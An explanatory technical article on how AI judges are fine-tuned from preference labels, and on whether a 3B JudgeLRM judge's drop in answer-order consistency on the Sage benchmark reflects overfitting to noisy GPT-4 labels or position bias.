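# Model size and noisy preference labels in fine-tuned AI judges

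## How an AI judge is trained from preference labels

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to rank finished models, to supply rewards during training, and to pick the best of several draft answers before a user gets one. A judge usually receives a question and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes adding a score for each and a written explanation. Some judges are general-purpose models working from instructions, while others are further trained on preference labels, which record which of two answers is better or a score for each. The effect of that training may depend on the model's size. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it made one 7-billion-parameter judge more consistent but made the 3-billion-parameter version less consistent. They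 suspected that the larger model was more robust to faulty labels.

The main reason for using models as judges is that they are cheaper than human experts. Feng and colleagues' consistency test needs 19,500 verdicts, which they estimate would cost under $7 and take an hour with a cheap commercial model, against roughly $82,000 and 100 days with human experts. Another reason is that older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, can score a wrong answer above a correct one. An example in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) asks how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band that released two, would have produced if they had made two more. Answer 1 is "4", and Answer 2 breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". A standard word-overlap measure gives the correct answer 0 and the fragment 0.30, while OpenAI's GPT-4, which supplied the judgements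 in the JudgeLM dataset, gives them 10 and 1 out of 10.

A prompted judge is a general language model asked to grade, perhaps with a list of criteria, and prompting doesn't change the model itself. To make a fine-tuned judge, developers train an existing model (the base model) on labelled judgements, which changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The parameter count is the number of these, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute the shift from prompting to fine-tuning to the biases of early prompted judges, and note that small fine-tuned judges can match larger prompted ones. Early fine-tuned judges were also more reliable at producing scores at all. When Zhu and colleagues prompted Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, it failed to output a pair of scores on 77% of their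 test questions, while their fine-tuned judges never had this problem.

The strongest general models can now judge well without fine-tuning. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether AI answers follow research-integrity norms, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the same rubric as three human annotators and matched the human majority about 91% of the time. The main reasons to use a small fine-tuned judge are now cost, speed and the option of running it on one's own machines.

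### One label, three methods

The album question can serve as a training example for all the usual methods. Its label consists of two scores, 10 for Answer 1 and 1 for Answer 2, and GPT-4's explanation that Answer 1 is accurate and direct while Answer 2 is incomplete.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers put the question and the two answers into a template and set the whole written judgement as the target text. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of each token in the target given those before it. If the model gives the score "10" a probability of 0.2, the penalty for that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this is the same loss function as in a model's original training on raw text, except that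 developers leave the prompt out of the calculation, so the model learns to produce judgements rather than questions.

Supervised fine-tuning has a weakness, which is that most of the target tokens belong to the explanation rather than the verdict. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that two judgements can have almost the same wording but opposite verdicts, for example when one rejects the first answer for faulty logic and the other rejects the second answer for the same reason. Both judgements can be correct, for different inputs. A model can learn the wording they share without learning which one applies. To address this, they use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of judgements about the same two answers, where only one judgement reaches the labelled verdict, and raises the probability of that judgement relative to the other. This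 beat plain supervised fine-tuning on all their datasets.

Reinforcement learning uses the label's scores but not its explanation. In *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own reasoning and then two scores, and a fixed formula turns the output into a reward. The formula gives 1 point for a well-formed output, adds 2 for picking the labelled winner, and subtracts 1.5 for picking the wrong one. It also gives smaller bonuses for scores close to the label's and for a margin at least as wide as the label's. For the album question, the formula works out as follows.

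| Scores given to Answers 1 and 2 | Format | Winner | Closeness | Margin | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 and 8 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The training algorithm compares each output's reward with the average for its group. If these four outputs were the group, the average reward would be about 2.6, and training would make the first three more likely and the last less likely. Another term in the objective keeps the model from moving far from its starting point. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

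Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose the label had the two scores swapped, with 1 for the correct answer and 10 for the fragment. The attempt that scored them 3 and 8 would then earn 3.0, the other three would earn −0.5 each, and training would strengthen the reasoning that led to the mistake.

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and no text. Developers usually build it by attaching a small extra layer, with random starting values, to a language model. Of the album label it needs only the fact that Answer 1 beats Answer 2. Write r(A) for the number that the model gives to answer A. The Bradley-Terry formula, the most common basis for training, turns two such numbers into a probability:

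P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ maps any difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 3 points for A gives about 95%, and a deficit of 3 gives about 5%. When the label favours A, the loss that training minimises is −ln P(A beats B). For a pair where the model already scores A 3 points higher, the loss is about 0.05 if the label agrees and about 3.05 if it does not. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore changes the parameters much more than a right one, because the model's prediction was already close to correct.

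Scalar reward models have mainly been used to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe from around the time of ChatGPT's release, in which developers fit the reward model to human comparisons and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on it.

### Where labels come from, and what a test measures

Some labels come from paid annotators. For Ye and colleagues' datasets, which total about 220,000 comparisons, one person chose the better answer and a second person verified the choice. Other labels come from ordinary users, such as visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, who compare the answers of two models and vote. Labels from stronger models cost less. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, and *FairJudge* (2026), a recent method for training judges, cites UltraFeedback as a large collection of the same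 kind. Developers can also create pairs in which the label follows from how the answers were made. For part of their data, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model distort an instruction and answer the distorted version, then labelled that answer as the worse one. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, either through random mistakes or through a consistent bias towards some feature of the answers.

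Developers use one set of examples, the training set, to adjust the parameters, and keep others back as a held-out test. Zhu and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples and held out 5,000. A judge generalises if it does well on examples outside its training set, and overfits if training has improved its results on the training set in ways that do not carry over to new examples. A judge might come to favour "4" over the fragment because it has fitted that particular label, or because it has learned the rule that a correct short answer is better than an unfinished one. Its verdict on the album question is the same in both cases, so developers can only tell which has happened by testing the judge on new questions.

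Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to both questions from the training set and unfamiliar questions. Nearly all of the judges did worse on the unfamiliar questions.

### Agreement and consistency

A held-out test usually takes its labels from the same source as the training set, so a high score means the judge has learned to predict that source. Agreement with labels from an independent source is a harder test. Researchers can test consistency without labels by swapping the order of the two answers, or repeating the question, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. They can also check whether a judge that ranks A above B and B above C ranks A above C.

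A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the source of the training labels favours length and picks the longer answer in nine of ten pairs, while independent experts pick it in five. A judge that has learned only to choose the longer answer agrees with the training source on nine pairs and with the experts on five. It is also perfectly consistent, because swapping the order of the answers does not change their length. A second judge agrees with the experts on eight pairs in either order, and on the other two picks whichever answer comes first. Averaged over both orders, it agrees with the experts nine times out of ten, but it is less consistent than the first judge.

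Real judges show similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4's labels on 89% of their held-out test and with human labels on 75% of another benchmark. The two tests used different questions, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4 itself matched the human labels on that benchmark only 66% of the time. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the prompted model Llama-3.1-8B was often inconsistent when the two answers switched places. It picked the correct answer in about 54% of pairs in either order, but in both orders for only 30%. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%.

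Training can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded their 8-billion-parameter judge only for being right in both answer orders, the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped fell from 37% to 29%, but accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. The last stage of training in *FairJudge* also rewards stable judgements. A scalar reward model always passes the swap test, even if its scores are bad, because it scores each answer separately.

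Inconsistency is still informative, because if one answer is better and a judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Feng and colleagues compared thirteen general models and found that the less consistent ones also made more errors against existing labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that consistency tracks accuracy across general models of very different strength, but weaker evidence about a judge trained on skewed labels, which may be consistent without being accurate, like the length-measuring judge.

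Inferring accuracy from consistency is much less safe. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two prompted judges score 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%. Their scores correlated with average human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34, although the nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97. Repetition is an easy test, because a judge that gave every answer 50 out of 100 would pass it.

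*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a comparable result for three current models grading legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance), yet each model correlated only weakly with the human average. But the average of annotators who barely agree is a poor standard, so the low correlations may be due to the human scores as much as to the models' scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes this objection more generally, arguing that researchers validate AI judges by their correlation with human judgement but seldom ask whether the human judgement is itself a good measure.

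The difference between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter judges depends on the measure: their consistency moved in opposite directions, but their agreement with labels was similar. Both judges come from Chen and colleagues, who reported only label agreement side by side. The smaller judge scored 83.72% against GPT-4's labels and 77.68% against human labels, while the larger scored 83.74% and 78.28%.

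## The result that prompted the hypothesis

Feng and colleagues' consistency test, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. Like other consistency tests, it needs no labels. The questions come from RewardBench 2, an existing test for judges, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, giving 30 verdicts. In each comparison, the judge writes an explanation and then names the better answer or declares a tie.

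The same questions appear in an easy set and a hard set, with different answers. In the easy set, six models of very different strength, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, wrote one answer each. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality. Twenty graduate-level researchers who compared a sample of the pairs of answers took an average of 7.3 minutes for an easy pair and 10.4 minutes for a hard one. Judging the easy set resembles ranking different models, while judging the hard set is closer to picking the best of several drafts by one model or supplying rewards during training.

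### Two measures of inconsistency

Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of answer pairs on which a judge's verdict is inconsistent when the order of the answers changes. Write y(A, B) for the verdict when A comes first: 1 if the judge prefers A, −1 if it prefers B, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge gives y(A, B) = −y(B, A). For a question with n answers,

IPI = (number of pairs where y(A, B) ≠ −y(B, A)) / (n(n − 1)/2)

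Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It also detects circular preferences, which IPI misses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found such preferences in AI judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by comparing each with a baseline model. If a judge's preferences are circular, the ranking can depend on which baseline the developers choose.

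In an invented example, a question has three answers, A, B and C, where A is the longest and C the shortest. The judge compares each of the three pairs in both orders, which gives six verdicts. Each cell below gives the winner in the order shown, then the winner after the swap.

| Judge | A and B | B and C | A and C | IPI | TOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | A, A | B, B | A, A | 0 | 0 |
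| Has circular preferences | A, A | B, B | C, C | 0 | 2 |
| Wavers on one pair | A, A | B, C | A, A | 0.33 | 1 |
| Always picks the first answer | A, B | B, C | A, C | 1 | 3 |

The circular judge never reverses itself, so its IPI is 0. Getting a ranking would require reversing its preference on one pair, which means changing two verdicts. The judge that always picks the first answer is inconsistent on all three pairs, and changing one verdict in each would produce a ranking.

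Feng and colleagues point out that TOV sets a lower limit on a judge's errors. If the answers have a true ranking, correcting every wrong verdict would make the verdicts consistent, so the judge must have made at least as many errors as the TOV. TOV sets no upper limit on errors, as the length-measuring judge shows.

The two measures also overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Every inconsistent pair requires at least one changed verdict, which means that with six answers the TOV is always at least 15 times the IPI.

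IPI combines random instability, where a judge changes its verdict on an identical input, with systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats these two causes of inconsistency separately. A high enough IPI can still show that order matters. If order has no influence and a judge picks A with probability a, B with probability b and a tie with probability t on some pair, two separate verdicts match with probability a² + b² + t², which is never below one third. Random instability alone therefore cannot push the expected IPI above about 0.67.

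### Results on the hard set

Feng and colleagues tested six fine-tuned judges and their base models. The two relevant here are JudgeLRM-3B and JudgeLRM-7B, which Chen and colleagues made by applying reinforcement learning to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Lower scores are better.

| Fine-tuned judge | IPI of base model | IPI after training | TOV of base model | TOV after training |
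|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.687 | 0.757 | 11.211 | 11.471 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.815 | 0.643 | 12.435 | 10.291 |
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.687 | 0.490 | 11.211 | 7.745 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 0.815 | 0.528 | 12.435 | 8.183 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 0.765 | 0.592 | 11.566 | 9.509 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.573 | 0.440 | 8.869 | 6.642 |

JudgeLRM-3B was the only one of the six fine-tuned judges that became less consistent than its base model. Its IPI rose by 10% and its TOV by 2%, while JudgeLRM-7B's IPI fell by 21% and its TOV by 17%.

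Before training, the 7B model was less consistent than the smaller model on the hard set, so it had more room to improve. The two models' changes in IPI (a rise of 0.070 and a fall of 0.172) differ by 0.242, and 0.128 of that is the gap between their starting points. After training, the 7B model was more consistent than the smaller one by 0.114.

Randomness in the judges' outputs is unlikely to explain the result. Feng and colleagues ran Sage ten times on each of two other Qwen models, and the standard deviation of the IPI was below 0.003 for both. The choice of questions matters more, but with 650 questions the standard error of an average IPI can't be more than about 0.02. The rise in JudgeLRM-3B's IPI is therefore probably real for that judge. But the comparison includes only one trained judge of each size, so we can't tell whether another 3B judge trained in the same way would also get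 worse.

The two Qwen2.5 base models and JudgeLRM-3B all have an IPI above 0.67. If they returned a usable verdict each time, the order of the answers must have influenced them. The simplest explanation for the smaller judge's decline is that training worsened its position bias. Its TOV fits this explanation, since inconsistent pairs alone account for at least 11.36 of the 11.47 changes needed.

Chen and colleagues also tested the larger judge for position bias by swapping the answers in held-out examples from the JudgeLM dataset. The share of consistent verdicts was 77.1% for the 7B base model and 84.5% for JudgeLRM-7B. Bias towards the first answer fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while bias towards the second hardly changed. They did not report this test for the 3B judge.

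All six fine-tuned judges were inconsistent compared with the general models that Feng and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest IPI on the hard set, at 0.250. Qwen3-4B, a newer model with only 4 billion parameters and no judge-specific training, scored 0.388, better than any of the fine-tuned judges. It also did slightly better than a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family (0.413), although that model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

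### Where the smaller judge became less consistent

The overall figures hide a split between categories. On the hard set, the IPI scores were as follows.

| Category | 3B base model | JudgeLRM-3B | 7B base model | JudgeLRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.758 | 0.909 | 0.847 | 0.765 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.677 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.695 |
| Focus (staying on the question) | 0.795 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.811 |
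| Mathematics | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Safety | 0.650 | 0.618 | 0.840 | 0.502 |

JudgeLRM-3B became less consistent on factuality, instruction following and focus, and slightly more consistent on mathematics and safety. Its TOV improved more clearly on mathematics, from 9.8 to 8.3, and on safety, from 11.0 to 9.5. On focus, its IPI of 0.930 is close to that of a judge that always picks the first answer.

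The larger judge improved in all five categories, with its IPI falling by about 40% on mathematics and safety but only about 10% in the other three. Training therefore helped most in the same two categories at both sizes. Some of this pattern probably comes from what the judges shared, such as their training data or the reward formula, while the smaller judge did worse in every category. The smaller model's general weakness alone would not explain why it held steady on mathematics, where one might expect weak reasoning to hurt most.

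On the easy set, JudgeLRM-3B became slightly more consistent overall. Its IPI fell from 0.530 to 0.515 and its TOV from 8.131 to 7.798, but these changes are small and may be due to the choice of questions. The split between categories was wider than on the hard set. IPI fell from 0.450 to 0.323 on mathematics and from 0.468 to 0.313 on safety, but rose from 0.562 to 0.640 on factuality and from 0.661 to 0.778 on focus. JudgeLRM-7B's overall IPI improved from 0.429 to 0.369. The smaller judge's problem therefore depends partly on the subject, and it appears on factuality and focus even when the answers differ clearly in quality.

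### Judges that improved at both sizes

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison because its judges started from the same Qwen2.5 models. Both sizes became much more consistent on the hard set, and the smaller judge ended up more consistent than the larger one, with an IPI of 0.490 against 0.528. Both improved in all five categories. On focus, where JudgeLRM-3B got worse, M-Prometheus-3B improved from 0.795 to 0.492. So not every judge trained from that base model gets worse in the way JudgeLRM-3B did.

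However, this comparison changes more than one variable. Pombal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on 480,000 examples in several languages, while the JudgeLRM judges were trained with reinforcement learning on 100,000. The labels also came from different processes. For much of the M-Prometheus data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher intended score counts as the better one in each pair. Such labels may contain fewer errors than scores that a model assigns to existing answers, but Pombal and colleagues did not measure their error rate. The result is compatible with the idea that a small model performs well unless its labels are bad.

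The 3B judge was more consistent on Sage's hard set, but that does not make it the better judge overall. The 7B judge was more consistent on the easy set, with a lower IPI (0.213 against 0.245). It was also more accurate on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 English answer pairs with labelled winners, where it scored 76.8% and the 3B judge scored 70.3%. Training had barely changed these accuracies. The 3B model had risen from 69.4% and the 7B model had fallen from 78.2%, although the same training had cut the 7B model's IPI on the hard set by 35%.

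### The hypothesis and its four claims

To explain the split between the JudgeLRM judges, Feng and colleagues hypothesise that the larger model has "sufficient reasoning capabilities to navigate noisy data", and that the smaller one is "more vulnerable to overfitting to specific data artifacts". They attribute the decline to biases in the training data and give three examples of faulty labels. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by retraining both judges on cleaner labels or looking for a particular artefact in the smaller judge's verdicts. Their experiments on reasoning used prompted judges.

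The hypothesis combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The first is that the labels are noisy. "Noise" can mean random label errors or systematic bias, such as a bias towards longer answers. A model can memorise random errors one by one, but they contain no rule for it to learn. For a judge to have picked up "data artifacts", the labels must be systematically biased, or something else in the dataset must predict them without reflecting quality.

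The second claim is that the small model learned such artefacts. The Sage results fit this claim less well than they first appear to. A judge that learned to prefer longer answers would become more consistent, so a rise in IPI suggests an artefact connected with position, or a different kind of problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training also raised the smaller judge's agreement with labels it had not seen, by about 11 percentage points for GPT-4's labels and about 9 for human labels on a separate benchmark. The gain on human labels would be surprising if the judge had learned only the quirks of GPT-4's labels, unless the human annotators shared those quirks.

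The third claim is that the larger model avoided the artefacts by reasoning. Its lower IPI doesn't establish that it avoided them, since a judge can apply a bad rule consistently. Consistent errors can be common. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of finance questions, for instance with the options reordered or the question reworded. Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong, so consistency was informative. But 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent, because the models were consistent on most questions. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the same problem applies to Sage. Better evidence would come from pairs in which the artefact favours the worse answer. Showing that reasoning made the difference would take a further experiment that varied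 only the reasoning. Both JudgeLRM judges write out their reasoning before they score, so the presence of reasoning alone cannot explain the gap.

The last claim is that size caused the difference. M-Prometheus shows that a 3B model can improve with judge training, which is consistent with the hypothesis because it only requires small models to do worse when the labels are bad. The direct test is to train models of several sizes on the same examples, once with good labels and once with corrupted ones, and see whether the corrupted labels harm the smaller models more. Even then, it would be unclear whether the cause was the number of parameters or the greater prior knowledge and better reasoning that larger models usually have. Feng and colleagues' explanation depends specifically on the reasoning.

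## How the two judges were trained, and other explanations of the gap

Chen and colleagues trained both JudgeLRM judges with reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. They made one pass through the 100,000 training examples of the JudgeLM dataset, in batches of 16. The prompt contains a question, two answers, and instructions to score each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to avoid bias from order, length or style. The judge has to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its scores between another.

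The two judges were trained in nearly the same way. The main difference was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It was about three times as high for the 7B judge (1 × 10⁻⁶) as for the 3B judge (3 × 10⁻⁷).

### The training algorithm and the reward

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes it as an online method, meaning the model learns from outputs it generates during training. The JudgeLRM model generates eight judgements for each example. Each judgement's reward comes from the formula in the album example, and the formula's exact terms are as follows.

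| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the tags are correct; −0.5 if a score is outside the range 1 to 10; −1 for severe errors |
| Winner | 2 if the scores give the same result as the label, which may be a tie; −1.5 otherwise |
| Closeness | 1 if both scores match the label; 0.6 if the winner is right and the scores are off by 2 points or less in total; 0 otherwise |
| Margin | 0.2 if the winner is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as the label's; 0 otherwise |

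The last two terms are small, but when Chen and colleagues removed them, the 7B judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8%.

GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the judgement did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a judgement more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The objective includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. It also limits each update by removing the incentive to raise a judgement's probability above 1.5 times its previous value or lower it below half that value. If all eight judgements earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the label has no effect.

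### The faulty labels

Feng and colleagues print three examples from the JudgeLM dataset to show that its labels are biased. In the first, a user asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. Answer 1 is "no". Answer 2 is a list of unrelated questions about barking dogs, sunburn and pillowcases, with a reply to the egg question near the end. The label scores Answer 1 at 2 and Answer 2 at 4. Answer 2 does say that the claim is untrue and gives a reason. Feng and colleagues are therefore slightly unfair to call it completely irrelevant, but it is hard to see why anyone would prefer it.

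In the second example, the task is to write a title for an article about technology and the music industry. One answer is a good title. The other starts with a usable title but runs on into a poem and an essay about global warming. Both get 10. In the third example, the prompt places the reader in a grand mansion. A detailed description of the house gets 7, and a shorter answer advising the reader not to disturb anything valuable gets 10. That difference in scores may be a matter of taste more than a mistake.

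Feng and colleagues present these as human biases, but the scores came from GPT-4. GPT-4 labelled the whole training set, while Zhu and colleagues checked and re-annotated the 5,000 held-out examples themselves. Using a single model to label the training set makes systematic bias more likely, because any tendency it had could appear throughout the labels.

Three examples are too few to show how common such labels are, and these three don't suggest a single shortcut. The egg label favours the longer answer, the mansion label favours the shorter one, and the title label marks a short and a long answer as equal.

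Zhu and colleagues' own tests provide better evidence of noise. When they swapped the order of the answers in the held-out examples, GPT-4 changed its verdict on about 14% of them. At most one of the two verdicts can be right in each case. If the training examples are similar and their answers are in random order, this sensitivity to order would make about 7% of the training labels wrong, not counting errors that GPT-4 makes in both orders. GPT-4 also gave different scores and judgements for most examples when Zhu and colleagues supplied a reference answer, although a different score need not mean a different winner. The hypothesis's premise that the labels are noisy is therefore well supported.

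### What a faulty label does during training

For the egg question, a judge that copies the label and gives scores of 2 and 4 earns the maximum reward of 4.2, while a well-formatted verdict for the correct answer, "no", earns −0.5. The effect on training depends on how many of the eight judgements copy the label. The table covers the case where the rest are well-formatted verdicts for "no".

| Judgements that copy the label | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each verdict for "no" |
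|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

If only one of the eight judgements prefers the rambling answer, the faulty label strongly reinforces that judgement, but if none does, the label has no effect. This suggests that a better model could resist noise by rarely producing the verdict that faulty labels reward. Suppose one model prefers "no" 98% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight judgements prefers the rambling answer is about 15% for the first model and 94% for the second, so most such labels would have no effect on the first model.

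This mechanism would support the hypothesis if the larger base model was more confident in the right answers. Chen and colleagues' results give little sign of that. On a set of human labels without ties, the 3B base model agreed with 74.3% of the labels and the 7B base model with 74.5%. The larger model might still have been more confident in the right answers on the pairs with faulty labels, but nobody has measured this.

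The same property of GRPO can also preserve a judge's biases. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in all eight judgements and the label correctly favours the second. Every well-formatted judgement earns −0.5, so the rewards don't push the judge towards the second answer. GRPO can reduce a position bias only where the judge sometimes picks the other answer. A small model with a strong position bias could therefore keep it even if every label were right.

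### Results on labelled tests

If the smaller judge had overfitted to the quirks of GPT-4's labels, it should agree well with those labels and comparatively poorly with human ones. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4's labels on the 5,000 held-out JudgeLM examples, and with human labels on about 1,000 examples from the PandaLM benchmark. They also trained a supervised version of each model on the JudgeLM data.

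The results include agreement and the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a given verdict is right) and recall (the share of cases with that label that the judge identifies). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Agreement, GPT-4 labels | F1, GPT-4 labels | Agreement, human labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base model | 72.29 | 71.23 | 68.50 | 51.57 |
| 3B supervised | 83.58 | 75.05 | 70.57 | 66.10 |
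| JudgeLRM-3B | 83.72 | 84.61 | 77.68 | 72.12 |
| 7B base model | 76.85 | 78.28 | 63.96 | 59.81 |
| 7B supervised | 82.00 | 83.06 | 73.57 | 67.98 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 83.74 | 84.73 | 78.28 | 75.05 |

The two JudgeLRM judges score almost the same on GPT-4's labels. On human labels, the larger one leads by 2.9 points in F1 but only 0.6 points in agreement. Much of the F1 lead seems to come from ties, which make up about a tenth of the human labels. When Chen and colleagues left out the ties, the F1 scores were 82.66 and 83.47, a gap of 0.8 points. With around 900 examples, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

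Which judge gained more from training depends on the measure. The 3B judge's F1 on human labels rose by 20.6 points and the 7B judge's by 15.2. But the 7B judge gained more in agreement (14.3 points, compared with 9.2 for the 3B judge), and without ties the gains in F1 were about the same (8.7 and 9.0).

The smaller judge doesn't seem to have learned GPT-4's quirks instead of learning to judge real quality. Its agreement is 6.0 points lower with human labels than with GPT-4's, and the larger judge's is 5.5 points lower. Zhu and colleagues found that 49% of the tasks in the human test belong to categories missing from the JudgeLM benchmark, so it is also a fair test of generalisation. But it can't rule out a shortcut that human annotators share, such as a mild preference for longer answers.

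The supervised judges' agreement scores fit the hypothesis better. Supervised training raised the 3B model's agreement with GPT-4's labels by 11.3 points and with human labels by only 2.1, while the 7B model gained 5.2 and 9.6. We would expect this if the smaller model had overfitted to GPT-4's labels. But the smaller model's F1 score on human labels rose more than the larger model's, by 14.5 points compared with 8.2. The treatment of ties may again explain the discrepancy, so this is weak evidence.

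### Reasoning in the larger judge

Chen and colleagues also looked at whether reinforcement learning helps most where judging requires reasoning. They divided the human-labelled examples into five categories and had GPT-4 rate how much reasoning each example needed. In the category with the highest share of examples needing reasoning (29%), JudgeLRM-7B's F1 was 4.5 points above that of its supervised counterpart. The two models had the same F1 in the category with the lowest share (7%), and the other three categories fell in between.

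This fits the idea that learning to reason improves judging, but it is based on five categories and covers only the 7B judge. The supervised judge also gave its scores before its explanation, so it could not reason first. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and when the judge reasons.

Longer outputs do not seem to explain the 7B judge's advantage, although it wrote more than the 3B judge during training. When Chen and colleagues added a bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, the 7B judge's F1 on human labels fell from 75.1 to 71.3, and its agreement did not change.

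The written reasoning may also not determine the score. In one example from Chen and colleagues, JudgeLRM-3B compares a polite refusal to give relationship advice with an answer full of advertising. Its reasoning rates the refusal "around 6", but its final score is 7. The difference is harmless here, but the reward does not penalise such mismatches.

### Position bias

The two judges perform similarly on the labelled tests, so an explanation of their gap on Sage has to concern consistency. The clearest clue is the smaller judge's IPI of 0.930 on the hard set's focus category. Random verdicts could produce an IPI of only about 0.67, so a value this high suggests position bias.

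To estimate how strong the bias might be, suppose a judge ignores quality, never declares a tie, and picks the first answer with probability q. Its verdicts are inconsistent whenever it picks the same position in both orders, so its expected IPI is q² + (1 − q)². An IPI of 0.93 requires q to be about 0.96 (or 0.04, if it prefers the second answer). The real judge may be more complicated, and could prefer the first answer for some questions and the second for others. The real judge's TOV in this category is 13.95, exactly what the inconsistent pairs alone require (15 × 0.93), so circular preferences add almost nothing to it.

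Faulty labels are not an obvious cause of such a bias. A judge would learn to pick the first answer from the labels only if they favoured that answer more often than they should. GPT-4's position bias was small and favoured the second answer. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the answers, 8.1% of its verdicts shifted in favour of the second position and 6.1% in favour of the first. This bias might have contributed if the smaller judge strongly prefers the second answer, but Feng and colleagues do not report which position it prefers.

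Noisy labels could still have an indirect effect. Labels that reward rambling on one question and brevity on another might teach a judge to pay less attention to the content of answers and rely more on their order. This would fit the decline on focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question, since two of the three printed labels fail to penalise text that strays from it. But the 7B base model had an IPI of 0.911 on focus before any judge training, so near-total dependence on order can arise without noisy labels.

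Zhu and colleagues had already reduced position bias without changing the quality of the labels, by adding copies of the training examples with the answers and their scores swapped. For a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples, this raised the share of consistent verdicts from 73.5% to 78.9%. Chen and colleagues do not mention using this method, and their reward formula has no term for giving the same verdict in both orders. Retraining the 3B judge with swapped copies would be a useful test. If its decline disappeared while the faulty labels stayed in the data, noise alone would be a poor explanation.

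Chen and colleagues' swap test, which covers only the 7B judge, gives much more favourable results than Sage. JudgeLRM-7B was consistent on 84.5% of the held-out JudgeLM pairs, close to GPT-4's 85.8%. It leaned towards the second answer, with 10.1% of verdicts shifting that way and 5.4% towards the first. Chen and colleagues compare JudgeLRM-7B with an earlier JudgeLM judge that scored 73.5%, but that judge had only 3,500 training examples. The same model trained on all 100,000 examples reached 82.6%, so the improvement over supervised training is much smaller than their comparison suggests.

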